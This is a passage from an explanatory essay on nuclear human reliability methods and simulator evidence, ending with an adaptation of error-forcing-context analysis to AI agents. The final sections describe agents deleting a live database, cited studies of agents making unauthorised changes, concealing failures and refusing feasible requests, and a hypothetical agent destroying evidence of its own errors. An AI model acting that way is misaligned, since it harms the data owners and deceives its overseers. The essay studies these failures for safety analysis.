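In the feedwater case, the auxiliary supply works at first and fails later, so the early readings mislead the crew. An ATHEANA analyst would look for the same situation using the guide word "late".

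The probabilities deserve less trust than the scenarios. CESA had no method of its own for estimating them, so the team used the first-generation Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Reer himself doubts that its error rates apply to decisions, and the team had to use judgement to adapt them for conflicting goals. The figure for ending safety injection looks especially low. A worked example in the NRC's 2000 ATHEANA report put the same error at 0.01 after a pipe or vessel break, and at 0.1 when a stuck-open safety valve caused the leak. The plants differ, and the American figures leave out the chance that the crew corrects its error, but even the lower one is about 150 times the Swiss figure.

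Reer and colleagues concluded only that the situations they had found deserved careful consideration. According to ENSI's *HRA*, a research summary by the Swiss nuclear regulator, analysts who applied CESA to a second plant in 2009 found six actions with the potential for this kind of error. Some were as important as human actions already in the plant's risk model. Together, the six had only a slight effect on the estimated frequency of core damage, and the analysts saw no reason to change the procedures.

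Podofillini, Dang and colleagues (2013) probably describe the same trial in *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor*. They estimated the probabilities by questioning experts in the way ATHEANA's developers recommend, and found that the leading errors of commission contributed about as much to risk as the leading omissions. This sounds more alarming than the regulator's summary, but both can be true if those omissions also contribute little to risk at that plant.

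Few organizations have done such a search. A 2017 survey by He and colleagues covered plants and technical organizations in Europe, Asia, Africa and North America. Four of the 17 that answered the question explicitly modelled the errors of commission that crews might make after an accident begins, and the effects of those errors on the plant. Twelve of 18 thought their treatment of such errors should or could be better.

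Reer and colleagues acknowledge that CESA covers only some types of error of commission. This is because the catalogue leaves out improvised actions that no procedure mentions.

### MERMOS: conduct that would succeed elsewhere

EDF developed its method, MERMOS (French for, roughly, "assessment of how operators carry out safety missions"), for a generation of reactors whose crews work through computerized procedures. EDF's older method counted departures from procedure as errors and gave each a probability. In *Human reliability data, human error and accident models*, Le Bot (2003) explains why he and his colleagues at EDF abandoned the older method. Observers had seen many errors in the more than 300 simulator tests EDF had run since 1984, but they found no mechanism that produced the errors. The chains of error that the models predicted were also hard to find in real incidents.

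One operator's error isn't enough to cause an accident. The operator or a colleague may notice it, or a later step in the procedure may correct it. An accident requires all of these defences to fail together, which would hardly ever happen if they failed independently. Le Bot concluded that they must depend on one another, and that counting individual errors was the wrong approach.

The new control room also made individual errors harder to define. The computer checks each step of a procedure and alerts the operator to any mismatch. An operator who then confirms the original choice has acted deliberately, and may be right. Le Bot therefore treats the crew, the procedures and the interface as a single "operating system". He takes the idea from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how pilots, instruments and manuals work together to land an aircraft.

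If the procedures are part of the system, compliance with them can't be the test of whether the system works, because the procedures would then be "judge and jury", as Le Bot puts it. Analysts instead define a mission, which is something the plant needs from the crew whatever the procedures say. For a leak through a stuck-open relief valve, one mission is not to leave the safety injection pumps off for more than an hour.

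### CICAs and failure stories

The method centres on the CICA, which describes how the whole system is operating over a period of time. *Modeling analyses and data in human reliability* (Arnaud, 2010), a thesis written at EDF, translates the French phrase behind the acronym as "Key Configuration for Accident Management". A CICA includes a configuration and an orientation. The configuration is who is in the team, how they relate to one another, and which instruments they have. The orientation is how they interpret the situation, what they prioritise, and how they treat their tools, for example by following the procedure step by step.

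Le Bot insists that a CICA is not a fault. Following the procedure step by step, for example, is usually a good way to run a plant. It becomes dangerous when the plant changes faster than the steps allow and the crew carries on because changing course takes time and effort. On this account, an emergency consists of stable periods, each with its own CICAs, separated by breaks in which the crew reorganizes, and failure occurs when a necessary break doesn't happen.

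Arnaud sorted the CICAs in EDF's files into just 14 families of action, then grouped these into five kinds. They concern how the crew manages its time, how it understands the situation and sets goals, how it treats the procedures, how it uses equipment, and what it delegates. For example, a crew that hands a task to one person or one device loses the check that the rest of the team provided.

To find failures, analysts take a mission and ask how the crew could fail at diagnosis, strategy or action. For each answer they write a short story, working backwards. They begin with the failure, then look for a CICA that would explain it, then for features of the situation that would explain the CICA. They must also explain why the crew wouldn't reconsider in time. Reer reproduces a story for the safety injection mission:

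- **Situation:** The crew thinks the reactor has enough water. Pressure in the containment building rises sharply. The supervisor agrees with the crew's strategy, and the safety engineer either agrees too or is out of the room.
- **Conduct:** The crew concentrates on the containment and is already thinking about a later goal.
- **Failure:** To limit the pressure and the release of radioactivity into the building, the crew reduces the flow through the leak by switching off the injection pumps.

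The published version doesn't explain why the crew fails to reconsider, but it may be because the two people best placed to object have already agreed or aren't there.

This crew stops the pumps, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, but for a different reason. It knows that the reactor is leaking and is responding to the leak. A reliable valve indicator, the obvious remedy for the 1979 accident, would not help here. The crew needs a reliable measure of the water in the reactor, or someone in the room who hasn't already agreed to the plan.

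### Attaching probabilities

Analysts give each element of a story a probability, on the assumption that the earlier elements have already occurred. The probability of failing the mission is then

P(failure) = P(residual) + the sum, over all stories, of P(situation) × P(conduct | situation) × P(no reconsideration | situation and conduct).

According to Arnaud, analysts may choose only from the probabilities 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Suppose, with invented values, that the crew wrongly thinks it has enough water (0.1), the containment pressure rises sharply (0.9), and the supervisor and safety engineer raise no objection (0.3). Multiplying these gives the situation a probability of 0.027. If a crew in that situation concentrates on the containment one time in ten, and then fails to reconsider within the hour one time in ten, the story has a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴.

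The scale's coarseness reflects how little anyone knows, but it means an analyst can't record an even chance, and moving one judgement from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the result. An analyst who writes one very specific, and therefore rare, story will also underestimate the risk unless he writes its near variants too. Arnaud counted 8,003 stories for 958 missions in EDF's database, or about eight per mission.

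The residual term covers stories that nobody thought of. Reer gives its range as 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which EDF's experts derived from values in the company's previous method. In the invented example, a residual of 10⁻⁴ would bring the total to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than a quarter of which would come from failures the analyst can't describe. In principle the term should shrink as analysts write more stories, but Arnaud reports that EDF leaves it unchanged because any one mission has too few stories to justify a reduction.

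Reer finds the range reasonable but says a residual is easy to postulate and hard to support with evidence. Even a poorly supported one guards against a mistake he found in an ATHEANA example. The NRC's analysts had examined how operators might wrongly cut back feedwater after the main supply failed. They kept only one error-forcing context, in which several level gauges fail while the crew is worried about overcooling, and estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ before recovery. They thus treated the error as negligible in every other loss of feedwater, although crews at Davis-Besse and at the Trojan plant in Oregon had degraded this kind of cooling while their level gauges were available. The lowest residual EDF allows would alone be 600 times the NRC's figure.

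### Three Mile Island as a failure to reconsider

Le Bot used Three Mile Island to illustrate the method, separating what started the crew's conduct from what kept it going. The factors that kept it going are more useful, because accident reports tend to concentrate on what started it. After the crew cut back injection, the water level in the pressurizer dipped briefly, as it would have if they had been right. The instruments detected no radioactivity in the reactor building, and the displays gave no record of how readings had changed. At 04:20 the shift supervisor, believing the plant stable, left the control room for about forty minutes. A supervisor from the neighbouring unit had come to help but spent his time collecting information and managing the printer, so nobody was left whose job was to question the overall picture.

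Le Bot also points out that, besides cutting injection, the crew was draining water from the system at the maximum rate for the same reason. A single CICA, "managing overabundant injection", accounts for both actions, so an analyst shouldn't model them as independent errors.

The later part of the accident fits the theory less well. At 05:14 the crew shut down two of the main coolant pumps because they were vibrating. The procedure required this, though some operators argued against it. From about then on, Le Bot says, the crew followed contradictory hypotheses and no longer had any overall logic. So he sees coherent conduct for roughly the first hour and confusion in the half-hour before the core was uncovered. The case is also a weak test of MERMOS, because its developers already knew how the accident ended.

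### CREAM and IDHEAS

The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) belongs to the same generation but doesn't include a search for misleading situations. The analyst starts with a known task and rates general conditions such as the time available and the quality of the procedures. The ratings place the crew in one of four "control modes", from "strategic" to "scrambled", each with a range of probabilities. In the longer version, the analyst also picks the most likely kind of mental failure for each step from a list of 13. Reer objects that the result depends heavily on that choice. Under the same conditions, CREAM gives a "faulty diagnosis" a probability of 0.2 and a "decision error" a probability of 0.01, without explaining the difference. CREAM also describes only the nominal scenario and tends to treat failures as omissions, so it offers little help to an analyst looking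 for harmful actions that seem sensible.

The NRC has since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. The version for reactors at power, produced with the Electric Power Research Institute, keeps ATHEANA's premise that an analysis of human failure should begin with how people think. Its developers also wanted to combine the strengths of existing methods and address their weaknesses. A later version, IDHEAS-ECA, also covers situations that the older methods didn't. The NRC says it added these because its staff increasingly had to assess them.

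### Choosing a starting point

The analyst's starting point affects which reasons he is likely to discover for the same action. For example, a CESA analyst finds the decision to stop safety injection in the procedures, which tell crews to stop once certain readings look right, and then searches for events in which those readings are wrong or misleading. That search leads naturally to Three Mile Island, but it would probably not lead to the crew worried about the containment, whose reason is unrelated to the conditions in the procedure. A MERMOS analyst can find that crew by asking what else it might be trying to achieve. But he has to begin with a mission, and there may be no mission to protect a coolant pump's seals if nobody has realized that starting the pump could be dangerous.

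| Start from | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario (ATHEANA) | Combinations of faults and timing that make a known event misleading | Errors in events the team didn't select, and in contexts it judged too weak to keep |
| A required action (CESA) | Familiar actions that do harm in an unusual event, across the whole plant | Improvised actions, and unusual reasons for familiar ones |
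| The crew's conduct (MERMOS) | Misplaced priorities, shared beliefs and the loss of independent checks | Harm that no defined mission covers, and plant behaviour the team doesn't know about |

CESA is the best choice for a first survey of a plant with detailed procedures. The catalogue is finite, another analyst can check it, and the search can find harmful actions that the existing risk model leaves out. ATHEANA suits a small number of events that already worry someone, when the team has the resources to study the plant's physical behaviour closely.

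MERMOS is most useful when the analyst already knows which failure to worry about and wants to know why a competent team would persist in it. It needs analysts who have watched real crews, preferably in a simulator, because the stories depend on their sense of what a crew would do. Outsiders will also find it hard to learn. Reer could not find a fully documented example in print, and Arnaud describes EDF's own analysts copying and adjusting earlier studies because a new one takes so much time and expertise. This copying makes new stories likely to resemble old ones.

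An analyst with enough time could use CESA to find the dangerous actions and then write MERMOS stories for the worst few. For the coolant pump, the analyst would ask who else in the control room might object to starting it, and what they would have to see before objecting.

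## How well the search has predicted real crews

The best evidence comes from two studies that compared analysts' predictions with how crews performed in simulated accidents. The larger, the International HRA Empirical Study, used a full-scale simulator of a pressurized-water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews each worked through four accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts applied various HRA methods to 15 human failure events in those accidents.

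*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the precautions against bias. The crews did not know the accidents in advance. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors finished reviewing the predictions before they saw any results.

The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in a nominal version and a harder one. In the first, a tube in a steam generator breaks and reactor coolant leaks into the steam side of the plant. In the second, the plant loses all its feedwater, and the crew should end up using feed and bleed. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of crews that failed each task.

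| Task | Failures, nominal version | Failures, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the broken steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor system quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower its pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop safety injection | 0 of 14 | Not examined |
| Isolate a leaking relief valve shown as open | Not examined | 0 of 7 |
| Isolate a leaking relief valve shown as closed | Not examined | 7 of 7 |
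| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators are dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start it within 25 minutes after that | No crew needed to | 0 of 7 |

A crew "failed" if it missed a limit the researchers had set, which was often stricter than the one a risk model would use. Many of the crews that failed completed the task later. For example, all 14 crews eventually found the broken steam generator, even in the harder version, where they lacked the radiation readings that normally indicate a broken tube.

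### The leaking relief valve

The relief valve task is close to a direct test of an error-forcing context. After a tube breaks, the crew lowers the reactor's pressure to stop the leak, and may do so by briefly opening a relief valve on the pressurizer. In the harder version, the valve stayed partly open after the crew tried to close it, and the crew had five minutes to order a second valve on the same line closed. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open gave the order in time, but none of the seven whose indicator showed it as closed, as at Three Mile Island, did so.

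If the indicator made no difference and crews were in effect divided at random, a split this clean in this direction would occur once in 3,432 tries. The crews that failed also had a coherent reason, since they believed the valve was shut and the procedure called for them to move on. According to the NRC, the reactor's pressure was steady or rising for five of six crews when they reached the steps for checking it, so the check gave them no reason to doubt the indicator.

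However, the NRC thought crews very unlikely to look beyond the indicator within the five-minute limit, and clearer signs of a leak would have appeared later. The result therefore shows that one false indicator can determine what competent crews do for five minutes, but not that they would hold the false belief for two hours, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. The researchers also built this context themselves, from a fault the industry had known about since 1979. The test is strong evidence that error-forcing contexts exist, but it did not measure whether an analyst would have found this one.

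### The stuck level gauges

In the feedwater accident, the procedure required crews to start feed and bleed when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. In the harder version, two of the three gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the steam generators emptied, so a crew following the instruction literally would never see that condition met. The procedure also required crews to try refilling the steam generators with a condensate pump, which in this version was too weak to refill them in time.

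Simulator problems left only ten crews to analyse, and seven of them started feed and bleed too late. According to the NRC's account, two of the three successful crews succeeded by accident. One had started safety injection early and the other had mishandled the steam generators. Both actions raised the reactor's pressure to a second threshold at which the procedure calls for feed and bleed. The third crew acted in time because an operator realised that the gauges were wrong, though he had to persuade his supervisor.

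In one of the crews that failed, the operators suspected the gauges but the supervisor disagreed. In another, the supervisor knew the readings were suspect, but the crew kept working to get water from the condensate pump. The other five crews did not notice the problem before the steam generators were dry, although two had the level trends on display.

These crews all had both a false belief about the water level and a competing goal that kept them busy, so the NRC could not tell which mattered more. The relief valve test avoids this problem because its two groups differed only in what the indicator showed. The crews also worked without the operator who normally looks after the steam side of the plant, so they were busier than they would have been at their own plants and may have failed more often.

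### What the analysts predicted

The ATHEANA team included Susan Cooper and Dennis Bley, two of the method's developers. For most of the difficult events, its account of how crews might fail was a good match for what happened. The match was mixed for the easier events, and the team described several failures that no crew made, as might be expected with so few crews. Most of its probabilities for the broken tube fitted the results poorly. Its probabilities for the loss of feedwater fitted closely, but the team had adjusted them after seeing how the same crews handled the broken tube.

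The CESA team, Bernhard Reer and Luca Podofillini, used CESA-Q, a version of the Swiss method that adds a way to estimate probabilities. They often identified the main conditions that caused the crews trouble, but in the tube accidents they sometimes gave those conditions too little weight. The NRC attributed much of the good analysis to the team itself and was unsure that less experienced analysts would do as well.

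EDF's own analysts applied MERMOS. The NRC grouped it with ATHEANA as a method that produces strong accounts of how a crew could fail, and found that such accounts often predicted what crews did. The probabilities attached to them were not reliably better than those from other methods. Both methods depend on expert judgement to assign a probability to an account, and outsiders can't easily trace how the experts reached it.

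Methods built around such stories did better on assessment and decisions, while those built around ratings of performance-shaping factors did better on carrying out actions. This is encouraging for anyone looking for coherent reasons, which arise mainly in assessment and planning. A team using first-generation methods left those stages out, assuming that crews needed no further diagnosis once they had entered the emergency procedures. It gave a probability of 0.02 to failing to isolate the broken steam generator in the harder accident, but half the crews failed.

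Even without the highest and lowest predictions for each event, the estimates differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the broken tube and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. Many teams underestimated the hardest events, including the relief valve shown as closed. Some correctly identified what would make an event hard but did not raise their probability estimates enough to reflect it.

Most teams were too pessimistic about crews that had failed to start feed and bleed in time, assuming they would probably keep failing. All seven such crews started it within the next 25 minutes, although the slowest had only a minute to spare. Once the steam generators were dry, the gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognise. Seven crews are too few to settle the matter, though, because even if each had a one-in-three chance of failing, all seven would succeed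 about 6% of the time.

The study's main weakness as a test of ATHEANA is that the researchers had already chosen the deviation scenarios and the unsafe actions. The NRC acknowledges that the study therefore did not fully test the search, which is the method's central feature. The team also had no operators or trainers from the crews' own plant, and its analysis seemed to depart from the process in the published guides. The results support the claim that experts who are told which situation and which failure to consider can often explain correctly why crews will fail. They do not show whether the experts would have picked out that situation from the thousands of others a plant could produce.

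### Four American crews

The NRC ran a smaller study at an American plant, partly to see whether analysts using the same method would agree. Nine teams made predictions using four methods or combinations of methods, and four crews worked through the accident scenarios.

In the first accident, an auxiliary pump appeared to be delivering full flow to the steam generators. In fact, a valve that someone had left open was diverting the water, and the control room had no indicator for that valve. All four crews worked out that the flow reading was false and started feed and bleed within the 45 minutes allowed, although the situation looks like a good error-forcing context on paper. The crews could see the steam generator levels falling, and they had time to act on that evidence. At Halden, the crews with the bad valve indicator had very little contrary evidence and very little time. An analyst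 judging a candidate context should probably examine the available contrary evidence as carefully as the misleading instrument.

A tube then broke in the first steam generator the crew refilled, and the incoming water could hide the rise in level. Three of the four crews failed to deal with the break in time. In another accident, an electrical panel failed, which set off many alarms and kept the crews busy while the reactor coolant pumps lost seal cooling. All four crews failed to protect the seals in time. This looks more like the icy roof than Three Mile Island, because the crews were overloaded and nothing made a harmful action look right.

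The teams' probabilities for most events differed by a factor of 10 to 30. They differed most, by a factor of about 1,000, on an ordinary broken tube that every team considered the easiest task. Liao and colleagues found that teams using ATHEANA agreed with one another somewhat better than teams using SPAR-H, a simpler method based on rating performance-shaping factors. They caution that two or three teams per method are too few to establish this. The comparison also covers only probabilities, so two teams could agree on a number and still disagree about why a crew would fail, or search the same plant and find different contexts.

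### Crews that surprise their trainers

Crews at Halden facing the same accident moved through the procedures at different speeds and by different routes, and their early choices changed the readings they saw later. The NRC found that the procedures did not cover the harder accidents in enough detail, which left much to the crews' own judgement. Analysts often assume instead that detailed emergency procedures keep crews within narrow limits.

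This fits the observation in the 2007 ATHEANA guide that crews sometimes surprised even their own trainers. However, a former trainer on the ATHEANA team at Halden based his estimates on how often he had seen crews make a given mistake, and these estimates closely matched the crews' actual performance. His experience came from other plants, which suggests that many crews share some habits. Because the estimates relied on his experience, it is also hard to credit the result to the method. A panel without such a trainer might have produced quite different numbers.

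### Fort Calhoun and the later cues

A crew that goes wrong at first may still correct itself. Dougherty argued that ATHEANA's developers had overlooked this, and cited the 1992 event at Fort Calhoun as evidence.

The event began at 11:36 p.m. on 3 July, the start of a holiday weekend. An electrical fault briefly stopped heat removal from the reactor, which shut down. Pressure rose and opened several valves, including a safety valve that failed to close properly. Nobody could isolate it. The technical adviser on shift was from a different team than the operators.

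The operators had to keep the reactor's water at least 20°F below its boiling point. The boiling point rises with pressure, so the front-panel pressure gauge, which read too high, made the water seem further from boiling than it was. About ten minutes into the event, the crew shut down two of the three injection pumps, which the procedure allowed when the margin was sufficient.

The senior operator then received two warnings. A safety display that compared the plant's three pressure readings indicated, rather cryptically, that they disagreed, but he apparently blamed a fault in the display. The adviser also reported the mismatch, but the senior operator rejected the report in favour of the panel operator's reading. About two and a half hours after the crew stopped the pumps, the display indicated a possible pocket of steam in the top of the reactor vessel, which Dougherty thinks the reduced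 injection may have caused. The crew handled the rest of the event well, and the error had negligible consequences.

ATHEANA's 1996 report included a worked example much like this, in which failed gauges lead operators to stop injection during a small leak. The analysts estimated a 0.15 probability that the operators would make this mistake and never correct it, which would lead to core damage. Dougherty accepted that a crew might stop the pumps but found it "not credible" that they would leave them off. At Fort Calhoun, a disk burst after 19 minutes on the tank that collects the valve's discharge, and signs of a leak appeared in the containment building. In the worked example, the core would take hours to overheat, and during that time the crew would see reactor water level and core temperature change. The crew would also repeatedly reach steps in its procedures for checking injection, and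 staff called in from home would assess the situation afresh.

His own estimate was 0.00025, or one six-hundredth of the original. He assumed an even chance that the adviser's warning would fail to correct the error. He then counted the emergency staff and two later sets of cues as three further barriers, each with about a one-in-seven chance of failing.

Dougherty was right that the example gave no adequate reason for the error to last. The Halden feedwater results also support him, since all seven crews that missed the deadline corrected themselves after the evidence became clearer. But at Fort Calhoun the senior operator received two correct warnings and explained both away, and the crew at Three Mile Island did not change their minds even though they had a burst disk too. Dougherty answers that the industry redesigned procedures, displays and staffing after 1979 to correct such mistaken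 beliefs. That is a good answer for a crew that doesn't know it has a leak, but a crew that knows about the leak and trusts a gauge showing enough margin would not find a burst disk surprising.

How quickly the cues arrive matters as much as how strong they are. Correcting an error after 20 minutes is soon enough if core damage is hours away, as in a small leak, but would be too late for several of the Halden tasks.

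### What the reviewers doubted

The developers heard similar criticism at a peer review in Seattle in June 1998, which Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues describe in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review of A Technique for Human Event Analysis*. The four reviewers were Erik Hollnagel, who created CREAM, Pietro Cacciabue of the European Commission's research centre, Oliver Sträter of the German safety organisation GRS, and Stuart Lewis, an American risk consultant.

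They liked the search more than the numbers. One thought its real value was as a systematic way to explore how actions fail, and suggested that a simpler version could be useful without any probabilities. Another expected it to reveal unsafe actions that existing methods missed, but warned that some of the most important ones would depend on subtle interactions that even a good team with plenty of time would struggle to think of. He thought no one could know how many the method would find until more people had used it.

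The reviewers complained most about the effort involved. The method needed a diverse and experienced team, and few organisations would pay for one without a clear benefit. One reviewer suspected that analysts could get the same insights more cheaply by other means. Others worried that different users would get different results, and that the method did not account for the influence of management.

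The developers accepted much of this. They agreed that analysts needed more guidance to produce consistent results, and that their treatment of recovery had to improve. They promised better ways of choosing which accidents to study, a quick reference guide and advice on using simulators. They replied that nothing in ATHEANA excluded management, but that nobody had an accepted way of modelling it. They resisted a proposal for tables showing the separate effect of each performance-shaping factor, because they believed that the factors mislead people in combination. The relief valve test at Halden shows how strongly one indicator can influence a crew when the procedure and the time limit leave little chance to question it, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

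Forester and colleagues said it "remains to be seen" whether the search would find many events that greatly increased a plant's calculated risk. The 2007 guide simplified the procedure, but the NRC's assessors at Halden still found its guidance too diffuse and complex, and too dependent on the skill of the analysts.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the revised method in December 1999. It thought the qualitative analysis was achieving its purpose, but feared that the work required would discourage people from trying it. It wanted a screening process as a priority, so that analysts could reserve the full search for actions that needed it. It also pointed out that the industry had already examined many departures from expected plant behaviour when it wrote its emergency procedures, and said ATHEANA's analysts should use that work.

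The developers' example of an accident that begins with a fire did not persuade the committee. The results did not seem good enough to justify the extra effort over simpler methods. The analysts also had not explicitly identified the error-forcing contexts that the method is supposed to be based on, so the example is poor evidence for that concept. The committee called for several realistic applications.

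The committee's remaining objection was that the developers' account of human error assumed that operators choose between goals, but made no formal attempt to study how they choose or how the time available affects the choice. Operators may have to weigh safety against economic cost, so the committee wanted analysts to consider the plant's safety culture explicitly. The delay at Davis-Besse fits this concern and may be the kind of case the committee had in mind. The simulator studies do little to fill this gap. Starting feed and bleed in a simulator spills no coolant and leaves the employer with nothing to clean up, so a crew may start it sooner there than it would in the plant.

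## Adapting the search to an AI agent

ATHEANA is useful only when an operator's mistakes have reasons. If an AI agent's mistakes were mostly random, analysts would learn more by counting them than by searching for the situations that produce them.

An AI agent's errors may be partly random. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic cite a 2023 survey in which experts judged more intelligent entities, including animals and organisations, to behave less coherently. The researchers divide a model's errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance), so that error = bias² + variance. If an agent deletes the same wrong file whenever a certain situation arises, it has a bias, and an analyst could find the situation. The analyst would have little to find if the agent deleted a different wrong file each time.

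*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, suggests that as models improve, a larger share of their failures have a reason behind them. In 557 failed attempts, four models missed a goal or broke a safety rule 1,580 times, and they stated a reason for 590 of these failures. Failures without a stated reason fell from 526 in the weakest model to 114 in the strongest, while failures with one stayed between 117 and 164 per model. Most failures in the two strongest models came with a reason. The cases where at least three models gave the same type of reason for departing from the aircraft's handbook clustered in four types of scenario, which is roughly what error-forcing contexts would produce. But a stated reason may not be the real one, and four models are a small sample.

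### Counterparts for the parts of a plant

Most elements of the search have a counterpart in an agent's deployment, meaning the particular job, tools and permissions that someone has given it.

| ATHEANA element | Counterpart for an AI agent | What changes for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal scenario | An ordinary run of the task in one specified deployment | Logs of earlier runs replace the plant's accident analyses |
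| Safety function | Something the deployment must preserve, such as the only copy of some data | No standard list exists |
| Procedures | The task's instructions and the developer's behaviour specification | The two may conflict |
| Informal rules | Habits learned in training | Only the agent's behaviour reveals them reliably |
| Instruments | Tool outputs | An accurate output may still leave out the important part |
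| Crew differences | Differences in prompt and sampling | One scenario can run hundreds of times |
| Time available | Deadlines and limits on the number of steps | The agent may act within seconds |
| Simulator | A copy of the deployment with harmless data | The agent may notice that it is a copy |
| Recovery | Approval steps, human review, backups | Many actions are irreversible, so checks must come first |

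An AI agent works from three sets of directions, written by people who may never have spoken to one another. The developer writes a behaviour specification, which sets out how its models should behave in every use. The company that deploys the agent adds standing instructions, and a user adds a request. The specification might require the agent to get approval before doing anything irreversible, while the standing instructions forbid it to wake anyone at night. When analysts draw the flowchart of decision points, they should mark each place where the directions conflict or don't cover the situation.

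Analysts can ask operators about their informal rules, but they have to watch what an agent does. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) compares runs of the same task with a cooperative simulated user and with a more difficult one, and counts only the errors that the agent could have avoided. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible interpretation, which closely resembles what the NRC calls primacy bias, people's tendency to give the earliest evidence too much weight. Some agents acted on unverified assumptions, took the first workable option without listing the others, or refused a feasible request because they wrongly inferred that the rules forbade it. An analyst could add any of these behaviors to the blackboard of vulnerabilities.

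A gauge gives a number, but a tool may return several pages of text, and the agent may use only part of them. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, puts misread and partly used outputs in one category. It separately checks whether the agent was pursuing the user's goal at all.

Crew differences are easier to study with an AI agent. Each piece of the agent's text is picked at random from a range of likely ones, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge, and changing the prompt adds more variety. A team can run one scenario a thousand times, compared with the 14 crews at Halden. However, all of those runs share the same training, so a blind spot in the model may appear in most of them, and at every company that uses the model.

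*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) rates the quality of the information and instructions given to an agent on seven criteria, which resemble performance-shaping factors. It reports that the ratings predict how agents behave in regulated fields. A company could use them to decide which deployment to examine first, but they would not identify which wrong action would look right to the agent, just as a low rating for a plant's procedures does not show which pump the crew will switch off.

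### An invented example: the database with the wrong name

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look after a server. A backup job starts at 2 a.m. and needs 200 GB of free space. At 1 a.m. the agent receives an instruction to make sure the space is available. Under its standing instructions, it may delete temporary files, old logs and test copies of databases, but not live data.

In the nominal scenario, the server has 40 GB free. The agent deletes 180 GB of old logs and temporary files, checks that 220 GB is now free, and stops.

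The server also holds a 300 GB database called "orders_test". Six weeks ago, engineers moved the company's order system onto it while they repaired the original, and they never moved it back or changed the name. The unsafe action is to delete this database. The agent's goal would be to make room for the backup to finish, and its belief would be that the database is a disposable test copy. "Belief" means whatever the agent treats as true when it chooses its next step. If the goal were appropriate and the belief were true, deleting the database would be correct.

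The analyst now applies the guide words to the nominal scenario, and asks of each deviation what would make deletion look right.

| Guide word | Deviation | Why deletion would look right |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The live and test databases have swapped roles but kept their names | The name identifies a test copy, which the agent may delete |
| Less | Logs and temporary files amount to only 60 GB | The server is still 100 GB short, and nothing else that the agent may delete is large enough |
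| Part of | The tool that lists database connections covers only this server, and the order system runs on another | Nobody appears to be using the database |
| Repeated | The agent's notes show that it deleted a real test copy of the same name on earlier nights | This is the usual solution and has caused no trouble |
| Late | The instruction arrives at 1:55 instead of 1:00 | There is no time to ask, and a failed backup would leave other systems unprotected |
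| No, not | The database's owner does not answer a question from the agent | The owner has had a chance to object |
| More | Orders are arriving quickly, and the files changed seconds ago | It would not, because the activity suggests a live database |

The analyst can rule out "more" as a dangerous context because it makes the truth easier to see, but it still suggests a remedy. The agent could check when a database last changed before deleting it.

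"Reversed" does no harm alone, because on an ordinary night the agent frees enough space from the logs and never considers the database. Nor does "less", because without "reversed" a database labelled as a test copy would be a test copy. Together they lead the agent to the wrong database, and "part of" removes the evidence most likely to correct the mistake. The analyst therefore combines the three into one context and treats "repeated" as a version of that context in which the false belief is stronger.

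"Late" needs its own context, because the agent may know that it has not checked. The unanswered question belongs in that context too, since a careful agent would wait for the reply at 1 a.m.

Two of the three faults, the wrong name and the incomplete tool, are present every night until someone notices them. Only the shortage of old logs varies. If old logs are short on one night in twenty, independently of other nights, the chance that all three faults occur together at least once in sixty nights is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. An analyst who assigned a small probability to each fault and multiplied them for a single night would have discarded the context as too rare.

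The chances of recovery look poor. After the deletion, free space rises to 400 GB, just as the agent expected, and the backup runs. The order system fails, but its alarm goes to a different team. The backup job also skips databases whose names mark them as test copies, so the latest copy of the orders is six weeks old. The wrong name therefore makes the deletion more likely and also leaves the database without a recent backup, and an analyst who treated these as independent failures would badly underestimate the harm. The late crews at Halden still had time to correct themselves, but the agent's command may take only a few seconds, so the protection has to come before it, for instance by requiring approval to delete any database.

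Agents have made mistakes of this general type. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of confirmed incidents with AI coding assistants, counts 47 cases of destructive deletion during system setup or configuration. It also found that agents that could not complete a difficult task often made unauthorised changes or concealed the failure instead of stopping to ask for help. The data include only reported incidents, so they do not show how often an agent given such a task will delete something important.

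The guide words may also need changing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" for AI systems. In one of its exercises, a person responsible for a safety decision spends 90 minutes applying these words without automated help to look for unrecorded weaknesses. "Assumed" would be useful here because it leads directly to the agent's assumption that the list of connections is complete.

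### Three kinds of coherent wrong action

In the combined context, the agent has the right goal and a false belief. If the database were named correctly, the agent would leave it alone.

When the instruction arrives late, the agent may have no false belief. It knows that it has not established what the database is for and that a failed backup would leave other systems unprotected for a day. The developers wanted it to care about both the data and the backup, but it makes the wrong choice when trading one against the other.

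Now suppose the agent has a goal its developers did not intend. Training rewarded it for a clean record of completed jobs, and it now pursues that record for its own sake. Last week it corrupted some orders, and the evidence is in the database. It knows the database is live, but it could use the request for space as an occasion to delete it and the misleading name as an excuse.

All three agents issue the same command, and the log entries could be identical.

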